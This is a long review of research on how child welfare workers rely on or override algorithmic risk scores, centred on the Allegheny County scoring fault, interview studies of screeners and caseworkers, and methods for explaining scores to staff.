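To measure automation bias, researchers need cases in which the tool's recommendation was wrong, so that they can count how often people followed it. That figure means little without the share of right recommendations that people rejected, since somebody who rejects everything will never follow a wrong one. The two rates are

over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed / all wrong recommendations

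under-reliance = right recommendations rejected / all right recommendations

Agencies can more easily measure how often workers agree with the tool overall, but that figure combines agreement with right recommendations and agreement with wrong ones. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two screeners each agree with it 80 times.

| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations followed | Agreement | Correct decisions |
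|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screener | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100 |
| Second screener | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60 |

The first screener uses the tool perfectly and the second uses it about as badly as possible, but their agreement rates are identical. A third screener might never look at the tool and still agree with it often, because the same records led them to the same conclusions. This is a real possibility in Allegheny. Before the county had the tool, screeners investigated 58 per cent of the referrals it would have flagged as high-risk, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 paper by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova.

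After the tool arrived, screeners investigated only 66 per cent of flagged referrals, which De-Arteaga and colleagues take as a sign that automation bias was limited. But the figure alone cannot show whether screeners dismissed the other third for good reason or out of algorithm aversion.

Comparing the number of times workers follow wrong advice and reject right advice can also mislead. If a worker follows 10 of 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 of 80 right ones, rejecting right advice is the more common error, yet the over-reliance rate is 50 per cent and the under-reliance rate only 20 per cent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors among 1,592 members of the US public and a smaller group of cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, and both groups rejected right advice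 significantly more often. The significance test compares how often each group made the two errors, so the result depends partly on how much of the advice was right.

The cadets were less likely than the other group to follow wrong advice, but they showed no similar advantage in accepting correct advice. An agency's training may therefore reduce one kind of error without reducing the other.

In child protection, it is difficult to say which recommendations were wrong. The model gives only a probability, so a score of 20 is not a mistake just because the child stays at home. A narrower standard, based on the Allegheny fault, is that a score is wrong if it differs from what the model would have produced with the correct inputs, although a score that meets this standard can still be a poor estimate of the child's risk.

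### How the fault worked

Many of the model's inputs were yes-or-no indicators or counts, such as the number of earlier events. When a screener asked for a score, the software looked these up in the county's databases, and for some inputs it wrongly returned zero. The model could therefore score a parent with a long history as if they had almost none.

The software then kept running as normal. It gave each child separate scores for placement and for a further referral, and the screener saw only the highest of all these scores. Any placement score of 18 or more also triggered the high-risk flag. With zeros in place of real histories, the scores were usually too low and many flags failed to appear.

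Screeners did not know about the fault, but they could open a separate program that displayed the families' records correctly. The county fixed the problem on 1 February 2019, according to Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022).

The researchers compared two scores for each referral: the one shown at the time and one recalculated later from corrected inputs. In 2022 the same three researchers published a longer analysis under the original paper's title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with Fogliato as first author. It covers 10,946 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017.

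| Score shown to the screener | Referrals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the recalculated score | 5,836 | 53% |
| Same as the recalculated score | 2,458 | 22% |
| Higher than the recalculated score | 2,652 | 24% |

Most of the errors were small, but near the threshold they could change whether a referral had a flag. By the recalculated scores, 2,849 referrals should have had a flag, but only 891 of them did. Another 41 had a flag in error. The fault therefore provides plenty of evidence about missing flags but very little about false ones.

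The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard. The county's records changed after the call, for example when somebody identified a different person as the perpetrator, so the recalculation sometimes used information that the screener could not have had. Investigations can produce such information. If they tended to raise the recalculated score, screeners would seem to have recognized that some scores were too low, when the higher scores could not yet have been calculated. According to both papers, these changes probably affected the scores less than the false zeros did.

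### Scores that were too low

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, screeners sent almost 60 per cent of the referrals whose true score was higher for investigation, but only about 30 per cent of the others. The displayed scores were in the same range for both groups, so screeners must have been using other information, such as the call or the records. The results of the investigations supported their choices. After visits by investigators, who never see the score, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores and for 15 per cent of the others.

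Larger errors made little difference. Among referrals that should have had a flag, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. If they had relied on the tool to identify dangerous families, the share would have fallen along with the score.

This is strong evidence that screeners didn't follow the score blindly, but it doesn't show that they detected errors. Screeners who ignored the score and judged each referral from the call and the records would produce the same pattern, because the families with understated scores had more worrying histories. This explanation is most plausible for scores in the middle of the range, which the caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts disregarded. If Allegheny's screeners did the same, a wrong score of 13 did no harm because it didn't affect their decisions.

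Some kinds of family were also more likely to get a wrong score. Fogliato and colleagues found that they could predict the size of the error from other facts about the case much better than by guessing. To account for this, they used regression, which estimates the influence of one factor while holding others constant. They compared referrals with the same recalculated score, adjusting for the month, the screener and the types of allegation.

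Screeners were more likely to investigate referrals with understated scores than other referrals with the same recalculated score, with about 1.7 times the odds. If they had corrected the errors perfectly, the odds would have been equal. The natural explanation is that these families were more worrying in some way that the recalculated score missed. Later outcomes support this explanation, since referrals with understated scores, once investigated, had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case.

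Cheng and Chouldechova measured how far the facts of the referral could explain the screeners' apparent skill. Among 14,475 referrals, they compared those with the same score on the screen. Screeners were 27 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral when its score was too low than when it was correct. The difference fell to 12 points after the researchers adjusted for the month, the supervisor and characteristics of the referral, including the allegations and the children's ages. More than half of the original difference therefore reflects facts that would probably have influenced any screener, with or without a tool. The remaining 12 points could come from the family's records or from what the caller said.

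Another of their comparisons suggests that screeners were responding to the families' real histories all along. During the fault, each extra point in the displayed score was associated with a rise of 0.6 percentage points in the chance of investigation, after the same kinds of adjustment. After the repair, the rise was 1.9 percentage points. If screeners were already relying on correct records, their decisions would match the score more closely once it was based on those records too. However, the county had also introduced a new model in November 2018, so the repair may not fully explain the change.

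### Scores and flags that were too high

Screeners reacted much less to overstated scores. When the score shown was too high, they investigated only 4 percentage points less often than when the same score was correct, again after Cheng and Chouldechova's adjustments. The researchers suggest that staff either find overstatements harder to spot or worry more about missing an endangered child than about making an unnecessary visit.

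Both explanations are plausible. The records may also make an overstated score harder to recognize than an understated one. If the tool missed a parent's history, a screener can find it in the file. When the score is too high, the file only looks less alarming than the score, and many screeners would assume that the score reflected something they had missed.

A wrong flag should influence screeners more than a wrong number, because it changes what they have to do. Both versions of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examine this, but their figures are not comparable because they make different comparisons and use different samples. The overall investigation rate after the tool was introduced is around 45 per cent in the first paper and 57 per cent in the second.

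De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 66 per cent of all flagged referrals but 57 per cent of those flagged only because of an error. This suggests that screeners and supervisors could tell correct flags from wrong ones to some extent. But if the number of wrong flags was close to the 41 in the later paper, the 57 per cent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

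Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (p = 0.02), which would raise a 50 per cent chance of investigation to about 71 per cent. They describe this as a slight tendency towards automation bias. The estimated effect is large, but the evidence for it is weak, because the estimate is very uncertain and not significant at the 0.01 threshold they set. Wrongly flagged referrals also led to services or a reopened case less often than similar referrals, as one would expect if some of the visits were unnecessary.

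The two papers' results are compatible. Screeners may dismiss wrong flags more often than right ones and still investigate more of the wrongly flagged families than they would have without the flags.

Screeners may have followed the score partly for reasons other than trust in the tool. They had to persuade a supervisor before dismissing a flagged referral but needed no such approval to investigate it. A screener who thought the flag was wrong might therefore have investigated anyway because it was easier, giving the family an unnecessary visit. Training screeners to question the tool would not fix a problem caused by the approval procedure.

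The missing flags are more puzzling. Fogliato and colleagues report that, of the referrals that met the threshold for a flag, screeners investigated 65 per cent before the tool was introduced and 77 per cent afterwards. The later rate was the same whether or not the flag appeared, so seeing the flag can hardly explain the rise. They point out that most of these referrals still had fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool's arrival may have led screeners to pay more attention to family history generally. Alternatively, the referrals that lost their flags may have been more serious in ways the data do not capture.

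Whatever the reason, the result makes it harder to credit the flag itself with changing decisions, as Rittenhouse and colleagues did when they explained why racial gaps narrowed among high-scoring families in Allegheny. About two thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing for at least the first 17 months of the period they studied.

### Wrong scores and racial gaps

The fault affected Black and white families differently. Cheng and Chouldechova found that scores for white children were more likely to be too high and that, at a given displayed score, those for Black children were more often too low. This made screeners look more biased than they were. At the same displayed score, they investigated referrals about Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those about white children. The difference fell to 0.2 points once the analysis accounted for whether the score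 was too high, too low or correct.

After the repair, a gap of 5.5 points remained between referrals with the same score. Adjusting for the month, the supervisor and the characteristics of the referral, such as the allegations, reduced it to less than 1 point. These factors explain the gap but do not necessarily justify it. For example, homelessness was among the ten most common allegations about Black children but not about white children, and screeners investigated more than 60 per cent of those referrals. Adjusting for the allegation treats homelessness as a neutral fact about the referral, although it may reflect poverty more than danger.

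Fogliato and colleagues reached a less reassuring result. In their analysis, a referral involving a Black child had about 1.5 times the odds of investigation at the same recalculated risk, both before and after the tool came into use. They studied an earlier period, adjusted for fewer characteristics and classified mixed households differently, any of which could explain the disagreement. Either way, an agency that audits its workers by comparing decisions at the same displayed score should first check that the scores are correct.

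### Whether newer staff do as well

Many of Allegheny's screeners had learned the job before the county introduced its risk score. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought this might explain why wrong scores did so little damage, and they asked whether staff who started later would handle wrong scores as well.

Cheng and Chouldechova studied 76 screeners. Eleven were seniors, who had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool came into use and at least 300 after. Sixteen were juniors, who had started after the tool came into use and had each handled at least 300 referrals. The other 49, mostly temporary staff, handled a quarter of the referrals.

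Juniors' decisions followed the score a little more closely than seniors' did. Between displayed scores of 5 and 15, the chance of investigating rose by about 11 percentage points for juniors and 8 for seniors. Juniors also investigated less often overall, by about 6 percentage points at a typical score of 13. Juniors may have relied on the score more, but the difference could equally mean that seniors gave more weight to factors outside the model, whether or not this improved their decisions.

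The fault allows a more direct test. Among referrals without a flag, senior and temporary screeners were 14 points more likely to investigate when the score was too low, and juniors were 15 points more likely. Juniors therefore did as well as seniors by this measure, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference of about 5 points.

It would be a mistake to conclude that experience without a tool is unnecessary.

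The juniors in this test had been in the job for less than two years. They worked with seniors and supervisors who remembered how to read a family's file without a score, and may have picked up the habit from them. An agency where nobody has ever worked without the tool would lack that source of training. Cheng and Chouldechova therefore advise agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve this knowledge.

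### Experiments and courtrooms

Research in other fields is less encouraging about people's ability to overrule algorithms well. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but people usually misjudged when and how to depart from it. Judges in the United States also regularly depart from such advice, typically for the worse.

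In one experiment that Cheng and Chouldechova describe, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to make predictions about defendants awaiting trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk assessment predicted less accurately than the algorithm did. They could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and they predicted higher risk for Black defendants than for white ones.

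As Cheng and Chouldechova note, such volunteers are a poor stand-in for hotline screeners because they lack the screeners' context and experience. They cannot question a caller or search a database. People can reliably correct an algorithm only if they have information it lacks, as Allegheny's screeners did. But judges also have such information, so it cannot be enough by itself.

A study of Maryland courts by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl is closer to the Allegheny case because the errors were accidental and the decisions were real. Court staff sometimes miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. According to a summary by Fogliato and colleagues, judges sentencing violent offences became more lenient when the recommended sentence was mistakenly short, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly long.

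Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, seem to have resisted errors that would have led to no action and accepted more of those that would have led to an investigation. Perhaps people scrutinise a recommendation mainly when it conflicts with what they would rather do. If so, an agency should worry most about errors that match its workers' inclinations. At a child abuse hotline, those are probably scores that are too high.

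How readily workers follow a score may also depend on the type of task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, such as finding a fault in an aircraft or a disease in a patient, where a correct answer already exists. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns forecasts, such as which students will do well. A screener has to do both, because the allegation is already either true or false but the score is a forecast over months or years. Screeners may therefore follow a score less readily than findings from cockpits and hospitals suggest.

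The same caution applies to AI systems that write text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Checking an AI-written case note differs from questioning a score because a screener in Allegheny who doubted a score could open the correct records, while a social worker reading a draft note of a home visit may have only memory or a recording to check it against. An omission error here would be a failure to restore something important that the draft left out, and the Allegheny results are not a reason to expect that social workers will notice what is missing.

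### Possible remedies

A popular idea is to have people decide before they see the recommendation, so they can compare it with their own opinion. Fogliato and colleagues describe the evidence for this and similar measures as mixed. Douglas County's teams worked in this order, and a high score hardly ever changed their decisions. Such limited influence would protect children from a faulty score but also prevent a good score from helping them.

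A remedy therefore has to be tested on both error rates. Suppose again that a tool is right 80 times out of 100, and that workers follow 72 of the right recommendations and 10 of the wrong ones. They make 82 correct decisions, counting the 10 wrong recommendations they reject. If deciding first means they follow only 5 wrong recommendations but also only 64 right ones, they make 79 correct decisions. The agency could truthfully report that it had halved automation bias, even though its workers made more wrong decisions overall.

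The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs and addressing the mental shortcuts that lead them to trust it too much. Knowing a specific weakness, such as the model's tendency to score families with no history in the records too low, is more useful to a screener than knowing its AUC. Before the launch, Allegheny gave its staff three hours of training on what risk modelling is, how the developers built the model and how well it predicted.

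People's first experiences with a system also strongly shape how they use it later, according to the same report. For its first four months, Allegheny's tool could not properly score children with no previous information in the database, such as newborns. This may have taught screeners to be sceptical early on. If so, a tool that worked perfectly at first could have left them more likely to be misled by a later fault.

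Earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks can increase over-reliance, while accountability to other people reduces it. In Allegheny, screeners had to justify dismissing a flagged referral but not investigating it, so they were accountable only for overriding the flag. Such a rule helps avoid missing children at risk but leads to some unnecessary visits. An agency that wanted to reduce both errors could ask workers for a short reason whenever their decision differed from the score, in either direction.

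De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the screeners' access to the original records and the time they had to inspect them. Reading those records probably protected children when the model failed. An agency that adopts a score to save time would remove that protection if it shortened calls or restricted access to records. Displaying the model's inputs might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they no longer needed to open the file, in which case the zeros would have misled them more.

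Overrides did not repair the tool. Screeners investigated thousands of referrals with understated scores without noticing the fault, because each saw only individual families and had no recalculated scores to compare. Technical checks are better suited to finding such faults. An agency could recalculate a sample of scores every week from the full records and look into any that differ. It could also watch for inputs that are suddenly zero much more often than in the data used to build the model. Neither check requires judgement about a child, and either would probably have caught the Allegheny fault within weeks.

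### Rules that require human oversight

Many governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable in public services. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, will require that people overseeing systems the law classes as high-risk be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* argues that rules requiring such oversight are unlikely to protect people, even where officials have real discretion and use it. Officials may fail to correct an algorithm's errors and may add inconsistencies and biases of their own. The Allegheny evidence partly counters this, because screeners there did limit the harm from wrong scores. But they had correct records, time to read them and experience of working without a tool, and a legal duty to be aware of automation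 bias provides none of these.

A stronger rule would require agencies to measure how well their workers oversee the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately giving screeners wrong scores for real referrals would be unethical. An agency could instead alter some of the scores on closed cases in a training exercise and record how often staff follow wrong scores and reject right ones. The results would be approximate, because screeners may behave differently when no child is at risk, but they would include both error rates.

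## Interviews and observation at work

Allegheny's records show which referrals screeners investigated, but not what screeners believed about the score, what pressure they felt to agree with it, or why they sometimes followed it against their own judgement. Researchers have learned about these things by watching workers use such tools and interviewing them, though the studies are small and some concern tools that do not produce a risk score.

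### What Allegheny's screeners knew about the model

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes about 37 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny. Cheng and colleagues almost certainly used the same fieldwork to explain the narrower racial gap, so the two studies are not independent. The researchers watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool. They also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about six minutes each.

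The county had used the tool for about five years by then, but most workers knew very little about it, and one screener asked the interviewer how the model worked. Most remembered being shown how to run the tool and view the score, but few could recall being told which facts the model used or how much each one counted. At least four of the nine screeners had never done the job without the tool, so they had probably missed the training before its launch.

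The county publishes detailed documents about the model online, but it gave its own workers little information. This was partly deliberate, because the tool's designers and administrators feared that workers would alter what they entered to get the score they wanted.

Workers investigated the model for themselves. Screeners read a family's history and bet on what the score would be. They discussed surprising scores with colleagues, although officially only one screener and one supervisor handle each referral. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, and compared the scores.

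Workers often guessed correctly whether a factor raised or lowered the score. They believed, correctly, that previous referrals and younger victims raised it. They also thought that listing more people raised it, which was true of parents and alleged perpetrators, but each additional child lowered it. Many thought that welfare records still counted, though the model no longer used them. One screener told the researchers that the allegation made no difference to the score, then added allegations of neglect and substance abuse to a truancy case and saw the score rise.

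The secrecy may not even have stopped workers from trying to influence the score. One worker, who had correctly guessed that the type of allegation affected the score, was reluctant to enter too many allegations in case they raised it unfairly. Workers who know less about a model can still try to influence its scores, but they are more likely to misjudge what will change them.

### Placement in two years or safety now

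Screeners and supervisors said that they base their decisions on evidence of immediate danger, whereas the model estimates the chance of placement within two years. One supervisor gave the example of a 15- or 16-year-old reported for truancy. The score may be high because the family has used several public services, but that does not put the teenager in immediate danger.

The developers intended this difference. They expected workers to concentrate on the present and wanted the score to remind them of the longer term. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's department described screeners' resistance as a matter of learning to trust the score. Kawakami and colleagues found that the resistance went beyond trust. Some workers were willing to consider long-term risk but did not know how to combine it with an allegation about last night. Others rejected the idea of screening on a two-year prediction.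 Training could help the first group, but a better explanation of the model would not answer the second group's objection, which is about when the state should visit a family.

One screener had also noticed in her daily work that contact with the agency itself makes a removal more likely, since only the agency can remove children. Critics find the same circularity in tests of these models on past records.

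Staff elsewhere had similar complaints. *A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) drew on 26 interviews in two US counties, seven observations and 11 focus groups. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the tool as additional information and as a source of accountability. But they said it fitted poorly with the content of referrals and with legal requirements, and reported technical faults and difficulty understanding its predictions. Developers and evaluators of the tool took part in the focus groups that checked the findings, which may have led some staff to soften their criticism.

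In Allegheny, all four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, in a hurry. One screener thought it could correct for her own reaction to a dirty house, which might be a moral judgement. Scores between about 10 and 14 helped least, and workers generally disregarded them, as did the caseworkers in Wildeman's transcripts.

### Pressure to agree

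Workers may follow a score for reasons other than trust. In Allegheny, an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often workers overrode the default decision to investigate. Nobody interviewed knew of a fixed limit on overrides, but workers felt that in some months they had made too many. Some admitted that they occasionally followed the score against their own judgement. One supervisor explained that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

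The caseworkers who had to carry out the investigations pushed for fewer of them. They complained to one supervisor about visits that seemed pointless, and the supervisor found the visits hard to explain to people who had not seen the score. While the researchers were watching, the same supervisor screened out a referral with a score of 13, partly to spare the caseworkers.

Workers also had to write down their reasons before they could override a high-risk flag. The designers hoped this would make workers reflect and report bad scores. Workers found it tedious. They often heard nothing back, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right after all. Some stopped giving feedback. Asking for reasons whenever a decision differs from the score, in either direction, would probably fail in the same way unless somebody read the reasons and acted on them.

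An agency that discourages feedback may also lose useful warnings. One supervisor had seen a score change from 14 to 7 when she reran the tool, with no apparent change to the referral. Kawakami and colleagues do not establish the cause, which may have been harmless. But observations like hers could have exposed the fault of 2016 to 2019 much earlier.

Workers thought they disagreed with the tool less often than before, partly because they had given up trying to improve it. To an observer, this would look like growing trust. It could also partly explain why screeners' decisions matched the score more closely after the county repaired the fault, though it is unclear from the interviews when workers began to disagree less.

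### Snow's study of practitioners in the UK and the US

In her 2021 article *From satisficing to artificing*, Thea Snow asked whether practitioners in children's services ignored their tools, deferred to them or combined them with their own judgement. She calls the last approach "artificing", after the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing", which means settling for a decision that is good enough. She interviewed 13 people for about an hour each and presented them with three invented cases.

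Nine of the 13 practitioners were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, five ignored it, and one deferred to it (some fitted two categories). These figures are the source of the often-repeated finding that over a third of practitioners ignore such tools and very few defer to them.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Only the four interviewees who worked in a US county had a tool that produced a risk score. The other nine worked in the UK, where one tool was a dashboard that raised flags according to fixed rules and the other produced a two-page summary of a case. Five of the UK practitioners had not used their tool in practice, because it was optional or its launch was late, so they described what they expected to do. At least two of the five people who "ignored" the tool were in this group. The sample was also not random, because the tools' designers arranged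 the interviews, and even in a random sample, five out of 13 would be compatible with a true share of about 14 to 68 per cent.

Snow also found that seven of the nine who combined the tool with their own judgement showed signs of bias. In one invented case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance. Snow told the practitioners that, a week earlier, they had closed an almost identical case in which the child was being abused. Several said this would make them more cautious, and she classed this as letting a vivid memory distort their judgement. But a missed case is also weak evidence that the tool underrates the risk to such children. Snow acknowledged this but thought bias more likely, because practitioners spoke of being worried or overly sensitive.

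She gives her practical advice in *Decision-making in the Age of the Algorithm*, a guide she wrote for Nesta, the British innovation foundation. It groups the conditions for artificing under three headings.

- **Context:** The tool has to fit the working day. One practitioner who visited rural schools often could not use hers because the internet connection was poor. Others were tired of being given new tools when nobody took the old ones away. Workers also need services to offer the families whom a tool identifies.
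- **Understanding:** Workers should know where the data come from, how recent they are and how well the tool performs. Many believed that their tool could not use written case notes when in fact it did, and they trusted it less as a result.
- **Agency:** Workers should help to design the display, be able to challenge the output and choose how to fit the tool into their work. Managers should discourage deference, but some had done so with such force that staff thought they should not use the tool at all.

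This is sensible advice, but 13 interviews cannot show that these conditions cause people to use a tool well. The causation could also run the other way, since someone who has decided to ignore a tool has little reason to learn how it works. Snow also found that people given the same training on the same tool understood it very differently, so more training may not be enough. One of the conditions in her article is that the tool confirms what the practitioner already expects, which is a poor reason to trust it.

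The Nesta guide calls artificing the optimal approach, but Snow's article concedes that nobody had yet shown it was better. The Colorado trial has since provided some evidence for it. The guide also encourages managers to tell staff that predictive tools learn constantly from new cases. That would mislead staff in a place like Allegheny, where the model changes when its developers build a new version.

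### Changing the inputs in Wisconsin

Devansh Saxena, Shion Guha and their colleagues studied a private agency in Wisconsin that provides child welfare services for the state. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) covers eight months there, with 55 meetings observed and 20 interviews. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) extends this to two years and 80 meetings, also with 20 interviews. The two studies probably share much of their data.

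Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths (CANS) caused the most trouble of any tool. It is a 104-item assessment, not a predictive risk model. A caseworker fills it in with information from the foster parents soon after a child enters care and then every six months. The state uses the answers to recommend mental health services, choose one of five levels of foster care and set the foster parents' pay.

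Workers changed the answers for several reasons. One child became severely depressed every year around the winter holidays, and a foster parent had to give up work to look after the child. The form covers only the previous 30 days, so staff raised the child's scores in advance. They also exaggerated children's needs to increase foster parents' pay, because the basic rate was low and losing a foster home would mean another move for the child. Some foster parents demanded the same pay they had received for the previous child. If a residential centre was full, staff adjusted the answers to fit whatever place was available.

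Under the pay rule, a foster parent who helped a child recover earned less after the next assessment. Exaggerated scores also sent children to therapy they did not need. Anyone who later fitted a predictive model to these records would treat the inflated needs as real.

Saxena and Guha use the term "repair work" for the extra effort staff make to get an acceptable result from a system that does not fit their cases. A tool that screened foster children for the risk of sex trafficking also created work by sending many more cases to a specialist team, which got no extra staff. Saxena and colleagues also cite earlier research in which decision tools made caseworkers less certain, because they had to reconcile the tool's assessment with their own clinical one.

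Moon and colleagues write in a 2026 summary of the field that caseworkers recognise the tools' limitations and deal with wrong outputs by changing inputs or overriding recommendations. That description is generous for Wisconsin. Caseworkers there corrected the form when they anticipated a child's annual crisis, but raising a score to satisfy a foster parent who treated fostering as a business was not a correction.

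Wisconsin's experience with CANS is a weaker reason to keep Allegheny's model secret than its managers might think. CANS staff could see every item and manipulated many of them, but they had strong motives, such as money and a shortage of foster homes, and they typed in all the answers themselves. Most of Allegheny's inputs come straight from databases. Its screeners can change the type of allegation and the people listed, but an agency could check those entries without hiding the rest of the model.

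The Wisconsin agency had also designed a tool called 7ei, which most staff liked. Teams meet to score a case in seven areas related to trauma, such as the child's relationships, and follow the scores over time, but the tool doesn't make predictions. The agency invested heavily in training, meetings and expert supervision to go with it, any of which might explain its popularity. Saxena and Guha write that 7ei leads to better outcomes for families, but their evidence is what staff said and did in meetings, and they had no comparison group. Only two of their 20 interviewees were case managers, who deal with families most directly.

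### What workers say and what they do

One Allegheny screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation. They then watched her change a recommendation from screening out to screening in after she saw a high score. "I have to recommend it," she said, although the score was below the level that makes investigation the default.

Similarly, a practitioner told Snow that even five warning flags would not determine her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the practitioner had met and thought safe, the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Social workers take pride in their independent judgement, so they may underestimate a tool's influence without realising it. Snow classified people mostly by their own descriptions, so if this is common, her study overstates how many ignore their tools and understates how many defer to them.

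Workers can also be wrong about a tool's wider effects. Cheng and colleagues simulated a policy of using only Allegheny's score, and it would have sent investigators to about as many children as the workers did. One screener, however, thought that following the score in every case would require at least 50 per cent more caseworkers.

Observation avoids some of these problems, though people may behave differently with a researcher beside them. Transcripts of real discussions, such as those Wildeman and his co-authors analysed, are better still, but they contain only what people say aloud. None of these studies can show how common an attitude is among social workers in general, because that would take a survey of a representative sample.

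### What workers want to know

Workers' requests for information are good evidence that they feel they lack it, but not that having it would improve their decisions. One Allegheny screener said she would pay more attention to the score if she knew how the model produced it. Paying more attention would help when the score was right and do harm when it was wrong.

The requests also differ in how easily an agency could meet them. A short document could list the data sources, but giving reasons for an individual score requires a new display. Other questions can't be answered by any explanation of a score, because they concern facts that nobody entered. In Wisconsin, for example, caseworkers wanted to know about the trauma behind a child's behaviour, and a therapist wanted to know why behaviour had worsened, since children often get worse when they start therapy.

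The table lists what workers asked for or said they lacked. The numbers show how many workers raised each point in interviews, so others may have agreed without mentioning it.

| What workers want to know | Where the request or problem arose |
|---|---|
| Which facts the model uses and how much each one counts | Eight of 13 workers in Allegheny (Kawakami and colleagues) |
| Which family members raised the score, and by how much | Four of the 13, one of whom wondered whether dead relatives counted (Kawakami and colleagues) |
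| How the score would change if a person or fact were removed | Several of the 13 (Kawakami and colleagues) |
| Whether the model uses databases that workers cannot open | Three of the 13 (Kawakami and colleagues) |
| How recent the data are, and whether they include case notes | Practitioners in the UK and US (Nesta) |
| How well the tool has performed | Practitioners in the UK and US (Nesta) |
| What a score in the middle of the range means | Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny (Kawakami and colleagues) |
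| How to use a two-year prediction when deciding about safety now | Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny (Kawakami and colleagues) |
| How the prediction relates to the current referral and the legal criteria | Staff in two US counties (Farley and colleagues) |
| How to justify the decision to the people it affects | Four of the 13 (Kawakami and colleagues) |
| Whether anyone has acted on their feedback | Screeners and supervisors in Allegheny (Kawakami and colleagues) |
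| What lies behind a child's behaviour, or a change in it | Caseworkers and a therapist in Wisconsin (Saxena and Guha) |

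## Tests of explanations with social workers

Workers in Allegheny wanted to know which facts had raised a family's score, and software can calculate that. Researchers have built or sketched displays of such reasons and shown them to child welfare workers, who liked some kinds much more than others. There appears to be no controlled experiment on whether explaining a risk score makes social workers' decisions more accurate. The closest evidence comes from members of the public and students doing other tasks, and most of it is discouraging.

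### Four kinds of explanation

A feature contribution is the amount by which one piece of information about a case raised or lowered its predicted risk. A display of contributions might show that a child's age raised the risk a lot and that the absence of earlier court cases lowered it a little.

Software can also find the past cases whose records most resemble the current one and show what happened to the children in those cases. A what-if explanation shows what the score would be if one fact about the family were different.

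A general account of the model describes what data it uses, how well it predicts and which facts matter most across all cases. Developers can measure how much a fact matters by shuffling its values among the cases, for example by giving each mother another mother's age, and checking how much worse the predictions become. The general account is the same for every family, so a worker could read it once in training.

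### How to calculate a contribution

A logistic model, the type used in the Colorado trial, does not add up probabilities, because the total could pass 100 per cent. It adds up log-odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and less likely events have negative log-odds. The model has a weight for each factor, and the factor's contribution for a particular child is

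contribution = weight × (this child's value − average value)

In a hypothetical model, the average log-odds are −3, a probability of about 5 per cent. One child has many past referrals, is under a year old and has no earlier court involvement.

| Factor | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (average) | | −3.0 | 5% |
| Past referrals | +1.2 | −1.8 | 14% |
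| Under one year old | +0.6 | −1.2 | 23% |
| No court involvement | −0.3 | −1.5 | 18% |

The past referrals seem to add 9 percentage points, from 5 to 14 per cent. If they came last in the table, they would seem to add 12 percentage points, from 6 to 18 per cent. Their contribution in log-odds is 1.2 in either position, so designers often draw the bars in log-odds, but a worker can't then read percentage points off the length of a bar.

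Some models also contain interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another. Suppose a model adds 0.2 for an infant, 0.4 for a parent's drug conviction and 1.0 when both are present. If the infant is added first, the conviction contributes the remaining 0.8, but if the conviction is added first, it contributes only 0.4. Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each fact's contribution over every possible order. The conviction then contributes 0.6 and the infant 0.4, and the total is still 1.0. Ten factors have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so software such as SHAP, the best-known method, uses shortcuts. In a logistic model without interactions, Shapley values in log-odds are the same as the simple contributions in the table if the calculation treats the factors as independent.

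Each factor's contribution to a risk score is measured relative to the average, so a correct explanation can look absurd. Zewe (2021) reports in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* that three past referrals for abuse may lower a child's score because the average in the database is higher. If the weight is 0.2 per referral and the average is five, three referrals contribute 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4. A screener who sees three reports of abuse listed as a reason for lower risk may well stop trusting the tool, although it is working as intended.

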